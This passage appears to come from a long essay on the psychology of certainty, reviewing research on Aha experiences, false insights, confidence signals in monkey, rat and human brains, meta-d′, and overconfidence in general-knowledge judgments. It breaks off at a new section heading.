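Koriat's students were surer of answers that came to them quickly. Sometimes an answer comes suddenly, after a period of no progress, and seems obviously right. Psychologists call this an insight experience, or an Aha. It is one of Burton's favourite examples of involuntary certainty. In the Mind Hacks interview *Five minutes with Robert Burton* (2008), he points out that nobody can will a feeling of "Eureka".

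Danek and Wiley studied what an Aha experience consists of in *What about False Insights?* (2017). They showed 70 students in Chicago short films of a magician's tricks and asked them to work out how he did each one. After each attempt, the students rated the strength of their Aha from 0 to 100, along with six more specific feelings. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty each helped to predict the strength of the Aha, whether or not the solution was right. Surprise was barely related to it (a correlation of 0.07). The link with certainty is partly due to the instructions, which had described an Aha as a solution that people feel fairly confident about without checking it.

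### How often an Aha is right

Solutions that come with an Aha are more often correct than those that don't. A common test is the remote associates problem, in which people see three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and look for a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* uses this and two similar word puzzles to compare the answers that more than 400 people said they found by insight with those they said they found by analysis.

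| Puzzle | Correct by insight | Correct by analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote associates | 63% | 38% |
| TriBond | 38% | 19% |
| LocBond | 63% | 34% |

The same holds for pictures. In *The influence of insight on risky decision making and nucleus accumbens activation* (Becker, Yu and Cabeza, 2023), people asked to recognise objects in stark black-and-white images were right 90% of the time after a strong Aha and 74% after a weak one.

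Salvi and colleagues also found this advantage in anagrams, picture-and-word puzzles and fragmented drawings. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* summarises their explanation that an insight comes complete or not at all. Someone whose insight hasn't arrived runs out of time without answering, while someone working step by step can guess from a half-finished idea. Some of the advantage may therefore come from bad guesses among the analytic answers rather than any special power of insight. Even so, the Aha can help a person decide whether to trust an answer, which the strong reading of Burton rules out.

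Students trying to explain magic tricks gave their correct solutions an average Aha rating of 66.5 and their wrong ones 52.3, although nobody told them which were which. But 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions, or 37%, were rated above the average for correct ones. If about half of the 654 correct solutions were also above that average, solutions with a strong Aha were right roughly 44% of the time and the rest roughly 32%. Solutions with a strong Aha were therefore more likely to be right than the others, but still usually wrong. The tricks were hard, and Danek and Wiley had encouraged students to type in any idea they had.

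### Borrowed certainty

In these studies, the Aha was about the solution that produced it. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, tested whether an Aha could also make people believe something else. They wrote 15 claims that are hard to prove or disprove, and scrambled the last word of each. A participant might see "Free will is a powerful ____" with the letters "oinliusl" underneath, and have 15 seconds to solve the anagram. The next page showed the whole claim, "Free will is a powerful illusion". Participants rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), then reported whether they had experienced an Aha.

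The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, split into two samples of 1,500 so that results from the first could be checked against the second. The second experiment had 1,564 participants. One group followed much the same procedure as before, with hints to make the anagrams easier. Another group solved each anagram without seeing the claim, waited ten seconds and then rated the claim.

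| Average truth rating | First sample | Second sample | Second experiment, no delay | Second experiment, ten-second delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With an Aha | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.54 | 6.20 |
| Without an Aha | 6.35 | 6.52 | 6.60 | 6.02 |
| Effect size (*d*) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small. With a *d* of 0.23, a randomly chosen rating from the Aha trials would be higher than one from the other trials about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the Aha made no difference. The delay removed the effect. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that an Aha makes a claim seem truer only if the two occur at the same time.

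Ease of reading doesn't explain the result very well, although it may explain why repeated statements feel true. A control group in the first experiment read the claims without anagrams, which must have been easier, yet they gave lower ratings (5.75 in the first sample and 6.22 in the second). Even among the anagrams people solved, they gave higher ratings when they had an Aha moment.

Exclusions weaken the comparison with the control group, though. Laukkonen and colleagues excluded anyone who solved none or all of the anagrams, or who reported an Aha on none or all of them. This removed 247 people from the first sample and 261 from the second, all of whom must have come from the anagram group, which lost more than a third of its members. The participant counts for the second experiment are also unclear. The paper lists 329 exclusions and 676 people in the analysis, which leaves over 500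 of the 1,564 participants unexplained, and its four group sizes add up to only 559.

A more serious doubt is that prior belief may produce both the Aha and the high rating. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion may guess the missing word from the sentence, experience the answer as sudden, and then rate the claim highly because they already believed it. The delay can't rule this out, because people in the delay group did not see the sentence while they worked on the anagram. Laukkonen and colleagues note that the most believable claims produced about as many Ahas as the least believable ones, but this compares claims, not the people who believed them. A better test would put the sentence next to an anagram of an unrelated word.

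The second experiment shows that claims seem truer when people complete them by solving an anagram. Much of this increase doesn't seem to depend on an Aha, since claims without one averaged 6.60, compared with 6.02 after a delay. The Aha probably adds something, but these experiments can't show how much.

An earlier experiment used claims that are plainly true or false, such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals" with the first word scrambled. According to *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026), people gave the highest truth ratings to statements whose anagram they had solved, especially with an Aha. This happened with false statements as well as true ones, even though solving an anagram is no evidence that the statement is true.

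### Planting a false insight

An Aha can also accompany a wrong solution. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to produce such false insights on purpose. It worked as follows:

1. Participants studied ten related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". This is semantic priming: reading the words makes others with related meanings come to mind more easily.
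2. They then solved four anagrams. One was a scrambled version of ENDANGER, arranged to look like GARDENER, which differs from it by a single letter.
3. They typed in their solution and reported whether they had had an Aha.

The 150 students in the first experiment had false insights on 37% of these misleading anagrams, compared with 7% to 9% of the other three kinds. Anyone who checked the letters would have found one extra N and one missing R.

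A second experiment, also with 150 people, tested priming with related words and resemblance to the wrong answer, both separately and together. The misleading anagrams produced false insights on 24% of trials when people had studied related words and the letters resembled the wrong answer. The figure was 12% with related words alone, 7% with the resemblance alone and 9% with neither. Both were therefore needed to raise the rate substantially.

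The mistake was fairly reasonable, because one of the four anagrams after each list was a word from the list and another was a related word, so people had grounds to expect a gardening word. Some participants may have worked this out deliberately. Grimmer and colleagues think the solutions came from unconscious processes, because people reported an Aha moment, but they did not test this directly.

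False insights also felt slightly weaker than correct ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated false insights 5.81 on average in the first experiment and 5.43 in the second, compared with 6.12 and 6.06 for correct insights. The strength of the feeling was therefore still somewhat related to whether the insight was correct, even in a task designed to mislead, but people would find it hard to notice differences of 0.31 and 0.63 points in their own feelings.

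People resist some misleading hints much better. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, Ammalainen and Moroshkina (2022) gave 98 Russian speakers anagrams that also contained a shorter word, just as LACDEN contains "dance" as well as its solution, "candle". While people worked, a picture of one of the two words appeared for about 17 milliseconds, too briefly for most of them to identify it. Pictures of the shorter word made correct solutions less common, but very few people gave that word as their answer, probably because it left a letter unused. People were also less certain of correct solutions after a picture of the shorter word than after a picture of the solution. A picture that most of them couldn't identify apparently affected how sure they felt, much as Burton would expect.

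### Writers and physicists

Many ideas can't be checked the way the solution to an anagram can. In a study that appeared in August 2026, McGuinness and colleagues reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists. Every evening for two weeks, the writers and physicists had described their most creative idea of the day, said whether it felt like an Aha, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later they rated the same ideas again.

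| Average creativity rating | At the time | Six months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers, Aha ideas | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other ideas | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, Aha ideas | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other ideas | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers' Aha ideas were initially rated 1.12 points higher than their other ideas, but six months later the gap was only 0.26. The physicists' gap shrank less, from 0.82 to 0.65. The ratings of the physicists' Aha ideas rose, but this isn't evidence that those ideas were their best, because the ratings of their other ideas rose too. The gap that remained after six months is better evidence.

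McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists mostly work on problems with one correct answer. A physicist can compare a new idea with established results, perhaps unconsciously, and the Aha may reflect how well the idea fits them. A writer's idea for a scene has no correct answer to match, and its value may become clear only after months of drafting. The writer has little to judge the idea by except how exciting it feels, so the excitement itself raises the writer's rating of it. The researchers call this the "Aha! glow".

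The diaries support this only loosely, because the participants rated their own ideas both times, for creativity rather than correctness, and nobody checked whether the physicists were right. The groups also differed in age and sex, and physicists sometimes do open-ended work, such as inventing a theory. A good mood in the evening might have made people both rate an idea highly and call it an Aha, and the mood would have been gone six months later. That could explain some of the writers' decline, though it is less clear why it would affect writers so much more than physicists.

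A laboratory study in the same paper avoids some of these problems, because the same 100 people did both kinds of task. They solved remote associates problems and thought of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. Two judges rated the uses for creativity. The strength of a person's insight had an average correlation of 0.59 with being right on the remote associates problems, but only 0.16 with the judges' ratings. Each extra point of insight, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with a rise of 0.27 in people's own creativity ratings but only 0.08 in the judges', both on five-point scales.

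The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. People who could not solve a word problem had to enter their best guess, and they could easily tell that a guess had come without insight. Judges also disagree about creativity, whereas a word problem has one correct answer, such as "cheese". But the two judges agreed well enough that allowing for their disagreement would raise the 0.16 only to about 0.17.

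### The Eureka heuristic

Laukkonen and colleagues explain these findings with a theory they call the Eureka heuristic (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). They propose that unconscious processes combine information and test possible solutions against what a person already knows. When a solution fits, it enters awareness with an Aha, and the person can act on it quickly without working through the steps that led to it. This is close to Burton's unconscious calculation of correctness, but it specifies that the calculation compares a new idea with existing knowledge, which Burton leaves open.

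The theory predicts that an Aha will usually be right if the knowledge behind it is sound, which fits the word puzzles, and that misleading knowledge will produce false insights. But after the fact, anyone could explain a correct Aha by good knowledge and a wrong one by bad knowledge. The anagram experiments are a better test because Grimmer and colleagues chose in advance what to put in people's minds, and they got the errors they had predicted.

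The theory explains borrowed certainty less well. The Aha from unscrambling "illusion" is accurate about the letters, but people mistakenly apply it to a claim about free will. To explain this mistake, the theory must also assume that people are bad at telling what an Aha is about. The writers suggest that the theory is also limited because it explains little about ideas that existing knowledge can't settle.

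The experiences of two mathematicians show that the heuristic can identify correct ideas but can also mislead. Yitang Zhang said of the idea behind his famous result on prime numbers, "I immediately realized that it would work", and it did, although the proof took him months. John Nash, who won a Nobel prize and suffered from delusions, believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. He explained that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". According to the Eureka heuristic, he had good reason to trust ideas that came to him this way, because so many of them had been right.

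### Is certainty a reward?

Burton thinks certainty feels good because it is a reward. In the interview with Lehrer, he describes rats that press a bar to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres until they drop, ignoring food and water. Cocaine, alcohol and gambling activate the same areas in people. He thinks it likely that this system also rewards learning, with feelings that range from a hunch to utter conviction, and that certainty can be nearly as powerful as an addiction.

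Brain scans give the first part of this some support. In *Ultra‐high‐field fMRI insights on insight*, Tik, Sladky and colleagues (2018) scanned 29 people as they solved remote associates problems in German. The nucleus accumbens, a brain structure important for reward, was more active when people solved a problem with a strong feeling of insight than with a weak one. Becker and colleagues found the same in 32 people identifying objects in black-and-white images. Pleasure and suddenness each contributed separately to the activity, which was highest when people felt both pleased and certain.

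The scans measure blood oxygen, not dopamine, the chemical messenger that Burton has in mind. As Becker and colleagues acknowledge, other messengers could produce the same signal, and the nucleus accumbens also responds to new or striking things, so activity there doesn't prove that a person is experiencing a reward. Both studies also compared strong insights with weak ones, so they can't show that certainty is rewarding when it comes without an Aha. Most certainty comes without one, as in Burton's example of knowing that Christmas falls on 25 December.

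People can also feel certain without feeling pleasure. In the magic-trick study the correlation between the two was 0.54, so they tended to occur together but were far from identical. Danek and Wiley mention a lawyer, described by the psychologist Max Wertheimer, who suddenly realises that he has burnt important documents. His insight is as convincing as any other, but it is horrible. A few of Picard's patients described great clarity during seizures without strong positive emotion. It seems more likely that people enjoy solving problems, and also feel certain when they solve them, than that certainty is itself the reward.

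Even less evidence supports the comparison with addiction. In the interview, Burton's only evidence is the smugness of know-it-alls. In a separate online experiment, Becker and colleagues found that an Aha can affect an unrelated choice about money. After each picture, people chose between a sure six cents and a 20% chance of a larger sum. They gambled 38% of the time after solving a picture with a strong Aha and 33% after solving one with a weak Aha. This small difference in risk-taking doesn't show that anyone craves being certain.

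Burton's more modest suggestion, that such feelings keep people working on ideas they can't yet prove, is more plausible. The writers and physicists felt more inspired and more self-confident on days when they had an Aha, though the inspiration may have caused the Ahas rather than the reverse. If Burton is right, overrating a new idea could help a writer who would otherwise abandon it. McGuinness and colleagues suggest the same, but they didn't record whether the writers finished more of their Aha ideas than their other ideas.

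## Judging moving dots: how the brain computes confidence

Nobody can measure how much evidence a writer has that a new idea is good, so it is hard to say how sure the writer ought to feel. Researchers who study perception avoid this problem by using tasks so simple that they can control the evidence. In the best-known task, a person or a monkey watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the viewer has to decide which way the cloud is moving. Researchers can make the decision harder by having fewer dots move together.

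The viewer also has to show how sure they are. People can rate their confidence. Animals can take a small, safe reward instead of answering, or wait for a reward that comes only if they were right. Every trial has a correct answer, and because each lasts a few seconds, researchers can collect thousands of decisions from one animal.

### How sure the viewer should be

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy information, specifies how confident a viewer should be. Suppose left and right are equally likely, and the brain sums up what the viewer saw in a single number, *x*, which is positive when the evidence favours right and negative when it favours left. Because both the dots and the brain's neurons are noisy, *x* varies from trial to trial even when the motion is equally strong. It follows one bell curve when the motion is rightward and another when it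 is leftward, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the two curves is called d′ ("d-prime"), and a larger d′ means an easier task. The rightward curve is centred on d′/2 and the leftward curve on −d′/2.

The best rule is to answer "right" when *x* is positive and "left" when it is negative. The chance that the answer is correct follows in three steps:

1. At a given *x*, the height of the rightward curve is proportional to exp(−(*x* − d′/2)²/2), and the height of the leftward curve to exp(−(*x* + d′/2)²/2).
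2. Since both directions were equally likely beforehand, dividing the first height by the second gives the odds that the motion is rightward. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves exp(d′*x*).
3. The logarithm of these odds is d′ times *x*. If *x* is negative, the viewer answers "left", so the log odds of being right are always d′ times the size of *x*.

Log odds of *L* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*L*), which gives these levels of confidence:

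| Size of the evidence, *x* | Hard task (d′ = 1) | Easier task (d′ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 69% | 84% |

This is a precise version of what Burton calls an unconscious calculation of correctness, with the details he leaves out. Even a perfect calculation sometimes leaves a person confident and wrong. On the hard task, a viewer with an *x* of 2 should be 88% confident and will be wrong 12% of the time.

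The two columns differ because the same *x* is better evidence on an easier task. To be well calibrated, a viewer needs to know both *x* and d′. Someone who mistook the hard task for the easier one would be 88% confident at an *x* of 1, when they should be 73% confident.

### Monkeys that take the safe option

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, tested whether monkeys behave as if they make such a calculation. Two rhesus monkeys watched the dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds, and after a delay they looked at one of two targets to report the direction. A correct answer earned a drink, and a wrong one led to a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished. Looking at it guaranteed a drink about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. The monkeys could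 not tell in advance whether they would get this option, so they had to work out the direction every time.

A monkey that wants as much to drink as possible should take the safe option whenever its chance of being right is below 80%. On the hard task in the table, that means whenever the size of *x* is below about 1.4. It would then answer on only 22% of trials but be right on 86% of those, compared with 69% if it always answered.

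The real monkeys showed a similar improvement. They took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief, and when they turned it down, they were right more often than on trials without it. Their accuracy improved this way at almost every level of difficulty, so they can't just have learned to play safe when few dots moved together. It also improved when Kiani and Shadlen repeated exactly the same dots, so the monkeys must have been responding partly to something that varied inside their own brains, as *x* does.

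Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 70 neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. These neurons fire faster as evidence builds up for one direction and more slowly as it builds up for the other. On trials where a monkey went on to take the safe option, the neurons' firing stayed at an intermediate level, even before the option appeared. This level didn't come from averaging a mixture of high and low rates, because a mixture would have varied more from trial to trial than the recorded rates did. Random fluctuations in firing helped to predict whether the monkey would take the safe option, even after Kiani and Shadlen allowed for the strength of the motion.

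The same neurons therefore carried information about both the choice and how likely it was to be correct. In a University of Washington news release, the two researchers concluded that "when the brain embraces truth, it does so in a graded way". Certainty thus seems more gradual than Burton's "circuit breaker" would suggest, although a monkey still has to stop at some point and choose.

### Rats that wait for water

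A monkey that takes the safe option gives no answer on that trial. It may have noticed only that its attention had wandered, without assessing any decision. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) raise this objection in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* and describe a task that avoids it. One of them, Adam Kepecs, had reported in 2008 that neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, signal confidence. The rats in that study could wait for a reward or give up and start again, and their choice showed only whether their confidence was high or low.

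In the new task, ten rats smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which was stronger. After a correct choice, water arrived following an unpredictable delay of up to eight seconds, while after an error the rats got no water and no signal that the choice was wrong. The researchers also withheld the water on 10% to 15% of trials to measure how long a rat would wait after a correct choice.

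Lak and colleagues worked out how long an ideal rat should wait. Their formula can be written as:

waiting time = τ × (log odds of being right + a constant)

Here τ is 1.5 seconds and reflects how quickly the water tends to come. The constant depends on how much the rat could earn by leaving. If confidence rises from 73% to 88%, the log odds rise from 1 to 2, so the rat should wait 1.5 seconds longer.

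The rats' behaviour fitted the model closely. Their accuracy rose from about chance on the trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on those with the longest. The easier the mixture was to judge, the longer they waited after correct choices and the less they waited after errors. Signal detection theory predicts the shorter waits after errors, because an error on an easy trial happens only when noise pushes *x* across the boundary, and *x* usually ends up just on the wrong side. As d′ rises from 1 to 2, the average size of *x* rises from 1.01 to 1.29 on correct trials and falls from 0.64 to 0.53 on errors.

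The researchers then injected a drug that silences neurons into the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats. The rats judged the odours as well as before, and their average wait did not change, but the length of a wait now predicted much less reliably whether they were right. Their waits became shorter after correct choices and longer after errors. In three other rats, the injections landed to one side of this region, and neither accuracy nor waiting changed.

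Four rats is a small group, but the result is hard to explain as a loss of patience or of interest in water, either of which should have shortened the average wait. The region's contribution is still unclear. Lak and colleagues think other areas probably compute confidence along with the choice and pass it to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, the drug might have prevented the rats from acting on their confidence without removing it.

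### How well people do

People's confidence in such judgments also helps predict whether they are right. Heereman, Walter and Heekeren (2015), in *A task-independent neural representation of subjective certainty in visual perception*, asked 22 people to judge either the direction or the main colour of a cloud of dots. Unusually, participants rated their certainty before answering. They were right on 88.5% of motion trials and 85% of colour trials when they chose the highest rating, compared with 65% and 60% when they chose the lowest. The strength of the motion and colour stayed constant for each person, so participants could not have produced this result by noticing which displays were hard.

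Brain scans suggest where some of this information comes from. In one experiment, 32 people judged the tilt of striped patterns while researchers used activity in the visual cortex to estimate how precisely the brain had registered the tilt. People were more confident when this estimated precision was higher. So the feeling of confidence seems to depend partly on the quality of the sensory evidence, as expected if the brain tracks something like d′.

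But people don't use this information as well as they could. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, found that people consider the uncertainty of their senses when they rate their confidence, but that simple rules of thumb describe the ratings better than the correct calculation does. In other perceptual tasks, people barely changed how much evidence they required for a high confidence rating, even when experimenters told them how difficult the task was.

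When people judge how confident they are, they also tend to neglect evidence against their choice. Suppose one picture gives 6 units of evidence for a face and 2 for a house, while another gives 9 and 5. The difference is 4 in both cases, so if the noise is the same, a viewer should be equally sure that each is a face. Someone who looks only at the evidence for the chosen answer will be surer about the second picture. In recordings from electrodes in the brains of six people who judged faces and houses, activity that favoured the rejected answer influenced the choice but had much less influence on confidence.

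Recent results disagree about how far this neglect goes. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed recordings of 54 to 203 parietal neurons at a time in two monkeys. Neurons for the winning side revealed more about whether the choice was correct than neurons for the losing side did. A common theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that confidence depends on how far the losing side is behind when the winning side has enough evidence to settle the choice. Using the winning side's firing just before the monkey answered, a statistical model could score a correct choice higher than a wrong one about 72% of the time. Neglecting the losing side may therefore lose less information than it seems to. These monkeys never reported their confidence, though, so they may not have used this information. *Distributed neural decision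 variables in human cortex shape decision confidence*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that in people who compared the contrast of two patterns, brain signals for the winning and the losing answer contributed separately to confidence.

A lasting bias causes a different error, because the calculation assumes that the boundary between left and right is in the correct place. Suppose a viewer on the hard task puts the boundary at 1 when it should be at 0. If *x* is 0.5, the viewer answers "left" and feels 62% sure, but the answer has only a 38% chance of being correct. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* describes experiments that shifted people's boundaries, for instance by letting their eyes adapt to a colour or a tilt. People were least confident near their own shifted boundary, where they were also slowest to answer. Their confidence reflected how consistent an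 answer was with their own way of judging, much as Koriat found for general knowledge, and they did not notice the bias.

Confidence can also spread between unrelated judgments. In *Confidence Leak* (2015), people judged both letters and colours, and their confidence in one judgment carried over to the next. The researchers think that people use their recent certainty to predict how clear the next signal will be. This is sensible when conditions change slowly, as when fog makes everything hard to see, but it adds error to people's confidence when the judgments are unrelated.

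### Measuring insight with meta-d′

Meta-d′ is the evidence that an ideal observer would need to produce a person's confidence ratings. For example, suppose three people are each right 69% of the time, which means that each has a d′ of 1, and each says they are sure on 45% of the trials they get right. They differ only in how often they are sure when they are wrong.

| | Sure when right | Sure when wrong | meta-d′ | meta-d′ ÷ d′ |
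| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal observer | 45% | 22% | 1 | 1 |
| Partial insight | 45% | 33% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No insight | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0 |

The person in the middle row decides as accurately as the ideal observer, but their confidence ratings would suit someone with half as much evidence. Meta-d′ is useful because, in theory, it doesn't change when a person becomes readier to say "sure", so a boastful person and a timid one can have the same score. If the strong reading of Burton is right, meta-d′ should be zero for everybody.

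### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, tried to change people's confidence without changing how accurately they chose, which would be impossible if confidence depended only on the evidence behind the choice. They first scanned 17 people who judged moving dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and trained a program to classify confidence as high or low from activity in the frontal and parietal lobes. Ten of these people then returned for neurofeedback, which trains people to change their own brain activity.

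Participants lay in the scanner and tried to make a disc on the screen as large as possible, because its size determined how much money they earned. They did not know that on some days the disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for high confidence, and on other days when it resembled the pattern for low confidence. When they were asked afterwards which kind of training had come first, five answered correctly and four incorrectly.

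Nine of the ten became more confident about moving dots after the high-confidence training, and seven became less confident after the low-confidence training. Accuracy did not change. In the researchers' model, the first round of high-confidence training added almost 0.4 points to the average rating, while low-confidence training had only about a third as much effect. The evidence that training can lower confidence is weak, because it barely reaches statistical significance, and only after a correction for the smaller effects of the second round of training.

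The high-confidence training raised confidence mostly in *wrong* answers, and meta-d′ fell, meaning that participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before. The fall in meta-d′ is tentative because it did not differ significantly from the change after low-confidence training, and the data come from ten people.

Cortese and colleagues conclude that the brain works out confidence at a late stage, after the decision, rather than reading it directly from the evidence. Kiani and Shadlen's work on neurons suggests the opposite, as does *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and confidence judgment*. In that study, monkeys reported their choice and their confidence with a single eye movement, and their behaviour fitted a model that processes both at once, not one that processes them in turn. The findings may be compatible if an early estimate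 of confidence forms along with the choice and later stages can distort it. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues, 2025) links confidence to two more regions, so it probably depends on a network rather than a single region.

### Blindsight

Brain damage can separate accuracy from confidence more drastically. People who lose part of the primary visual cortex, where most visual information first reaches the cortex, become blind in the matching part of their field of view. Some can still answer questions about what is there if someone makes them guess, a condition called blindsight. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied a patient known as D.B., who could point to lights in his blind area and tell an X from an O, but insisted that he had seen nothing.

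Cortese and colleagues note that patients with blindsight say they are "just guessing" even when they are right. Some evidence evidently reaches the part of the brain that makes the choice without affecting the patient's certainty. This is the reverse of an ecstatic seizure, in which the patient feels certain without evidence. If a patient with blindsight was right 80% of the time and called every answer a guess, his confidence would be badly calibrated and have no sensitivity.

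Patients with blindsight might have a faint impression but call it a guess because it is so unlike normal sight. Blindsight would then be an extreme case of caution rather than a complete absence of confidence. Even so, their confidence would be too low for the evidence they have, because most people who could tell an X from an O that well would be fairly sure of their answers. This mismatch results from damage to a particular part of the brain, so it is weak evidence about how closely confidence follows evidence in people with healthy vision.

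### Dots and radical beliefs

Some people are better than others at telling when they have misjudged the dots, and this may be related to how they hold their political beliefs. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, tested 381 Americans and then repeated the study with another 417. Participants decided which of two flickering patches contained more dots, rated their confidence, and earned more if their ratings matched their accuracy. They also filled in questionnaires about politics, which the researchers used to measure two features of radicalism, which they called dogmatic intolerance and authoritarianism. People on both the far left and the far right tended to score high on dogmatic intolerance.

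More dogmatic people judged the dots as accurately as others and were no more confident overall, but they had a lower meta-d′. They were too sure of their wrong answers. The results for authoritarianism were similar but weaker. More conservative people tended to be somewhat overconfident but had no less insight into their errors.

In a second task, participants saw more dots after choosing but before rating their confidence. Dogmatic people raised their confidence about as much as everyone else when they had chosen correctly, but lowered it less when they had chosen wrongly. A model in which people add a fixed amount of evidence for the option they chose described this best. On the hard task in the earlier example, adding 0.5 to an *x* of 1 would raise confidence from 73% to 82%.

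Party loyalty or a wish to look good can't easily explain these results, because nobody has a political stake in which patch has more dots. But the relationship is very weak. Dogmatic intolerance and meta-d′ shared only about 1% of their variation in each sample. If we picked two people at random, the more dogmatic one would have the lower meta-d′ about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The study also can't show that poor insight makes people dogmatic. Both might come from a third trait, such as a reluctance to reconsider anything.

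*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a 2025 review, describes similar links. People with poor insight into their perceptual judgments were especially unlikely to be influenced by public opinion on views they held with moral conviction. The review concludes that metacognition has a fundamental role in rigid beliefs. That seems premature if the other links are as weak as the one Rollwage and colleagues found.

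### From dots to convictions

For simple perceptual judgments, the evidence strongly favours the moderate reading of Burton. Monkeys, rats and people are all right more often when they are more confident, even when the difficulty stays the same, and researchers have found neurons that carry the relevant information. Burton also seems to be right that much of the process happens outside awareness, since Cortese and colleagues' participants became more confident without knowing why. The animal experiments show that a rat's brain contains an estimate of whether it was right, but they can't settle whether a rat that waits eight seconds for water *feels* certain.

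Convictions about ideas may depend on some of the same processes. In rats, single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex signal confidence whether the animal is judging smells or sounds. Heereman and colleagues found that activity in several areas of the human brain varied with certainty about both colour and motion. Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, scanned 14 people who rated testable statements such as "Hamsters are more common as pets than Turtles" and non-testable ones such as "Giving love to others is the most important thing in my life". Certainty about both kinds of statement went with activity in a common network, including the medial prefrontal cortex.

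An overlap on a brain scan is weak evidence that the brain makes the same calculation in both cases, because each of these areas does many things. The results for the insula, where electrical stimulation can cause ecstatic certainty, also conflict. It was more active in Heereman's participants when they were unsure about the dots, but more active in Howlett and Paulus's when they were sure of a statement nobody could test. Fourteen people are too few to explain the difference.

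A more basic reason to doubt that confidence about ideas works as well as confidence about dots is that mistaken ideas can go uncorrected. A monkey in Kiani and Shadlen's experiment got a drink or a time-out after each answer, so it had thousands of chances to learn how far to trust its evidence. People get similar practice with vision throughout their lives, since they soon find out when they misjudge where a step is. Someone who has become sure that free will is an illusion gets no such feedback. If the brain uses the same calculation for that belief, it must guess at d′ and can keep using a bad guess indefinitely.

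## Odds of a million to one: overconfidence and how feedback reduces it

Unlike the monkeys that judged moving dots, people who answer general-knowledge questions in a laboratory often get no feedback, and psychologists have repeatedly found them overconfident. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977 on how often people are wrong when they say they are certain.

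### People who would bet on it

In the first experiment, people answered hundreds of questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that each answer was right. According to Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, only 70% to 85% of the answers they called 100% certain were correct. (Absinthe is a liqueur. Many people confuse it with amethyst.)

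A percentage scale stops at 100, so some of these people may have been only nearly sure and rounded up. The second experiment therefore used odds, which have no upper limit. People saw pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, chose the one that kills more Americans, and gave the odds that they were right. Odds of 3:1 mean three chances of being right for every chance of being wrong, or 75%. The odds people gave matched their accuracy fairly well up to about that level, but not above it.

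| Odds people gave | Correct answers | Odds they should have given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100:1 | 73% | 2.7:1 |
| 1,000:1 | 81% | 4.3:1 |
| 1,000,000:1 | 90% | 9:1 |

The people who gave odds of a million to one were wrong on one in ten of those answers, when they should have been wrong on about one in a million.

In a further experiment, people were overconfident even after the researchers gave them a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities and a chart for converting one into the other. They still gave odds of at least 50:1 when about 4:1 was warranted, and 1,000:1 when 5:1 was.

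To test whether people meant the odds they gave, the researchers asked 42 people whether they would bet money on the answers they had rated at 50:1 or better. Thirty-nine were willing, although they would have lost more than $140 between them. In the last experiment, 13 of 19 people agreed to play for real. At odds of 50:1, about 2% of answers should be wrong, but 12% were. Every player lost between $1 and $11, but the experimenters did not collect the money.

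These people were badly calibrated, but they were still right more often when they were more confident. Their accuracy rose from 73% at odds of 100:1 to 90% at a million to one, so their error rate fell by nearly two-thirds. On the strong reading of Burton, accuracy should not have risen at all.

Plous describes a survey that seems to support the strong reading better, but the respondents may have been mostly guessing. He and Philip Zimbardo gave readers of *Psychology Today* ten descriptions of American or Soviet military actions and policies, with the countries' names removed, and asked which superpower each one concerned. Among 3,500 people, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.08. They averaged 4.9 correct answers out of 10, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. If they were mostly guessing, whether an answer was right depended mostly on chance,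 so their confidence could hardly have predicted it.

### Trick questions

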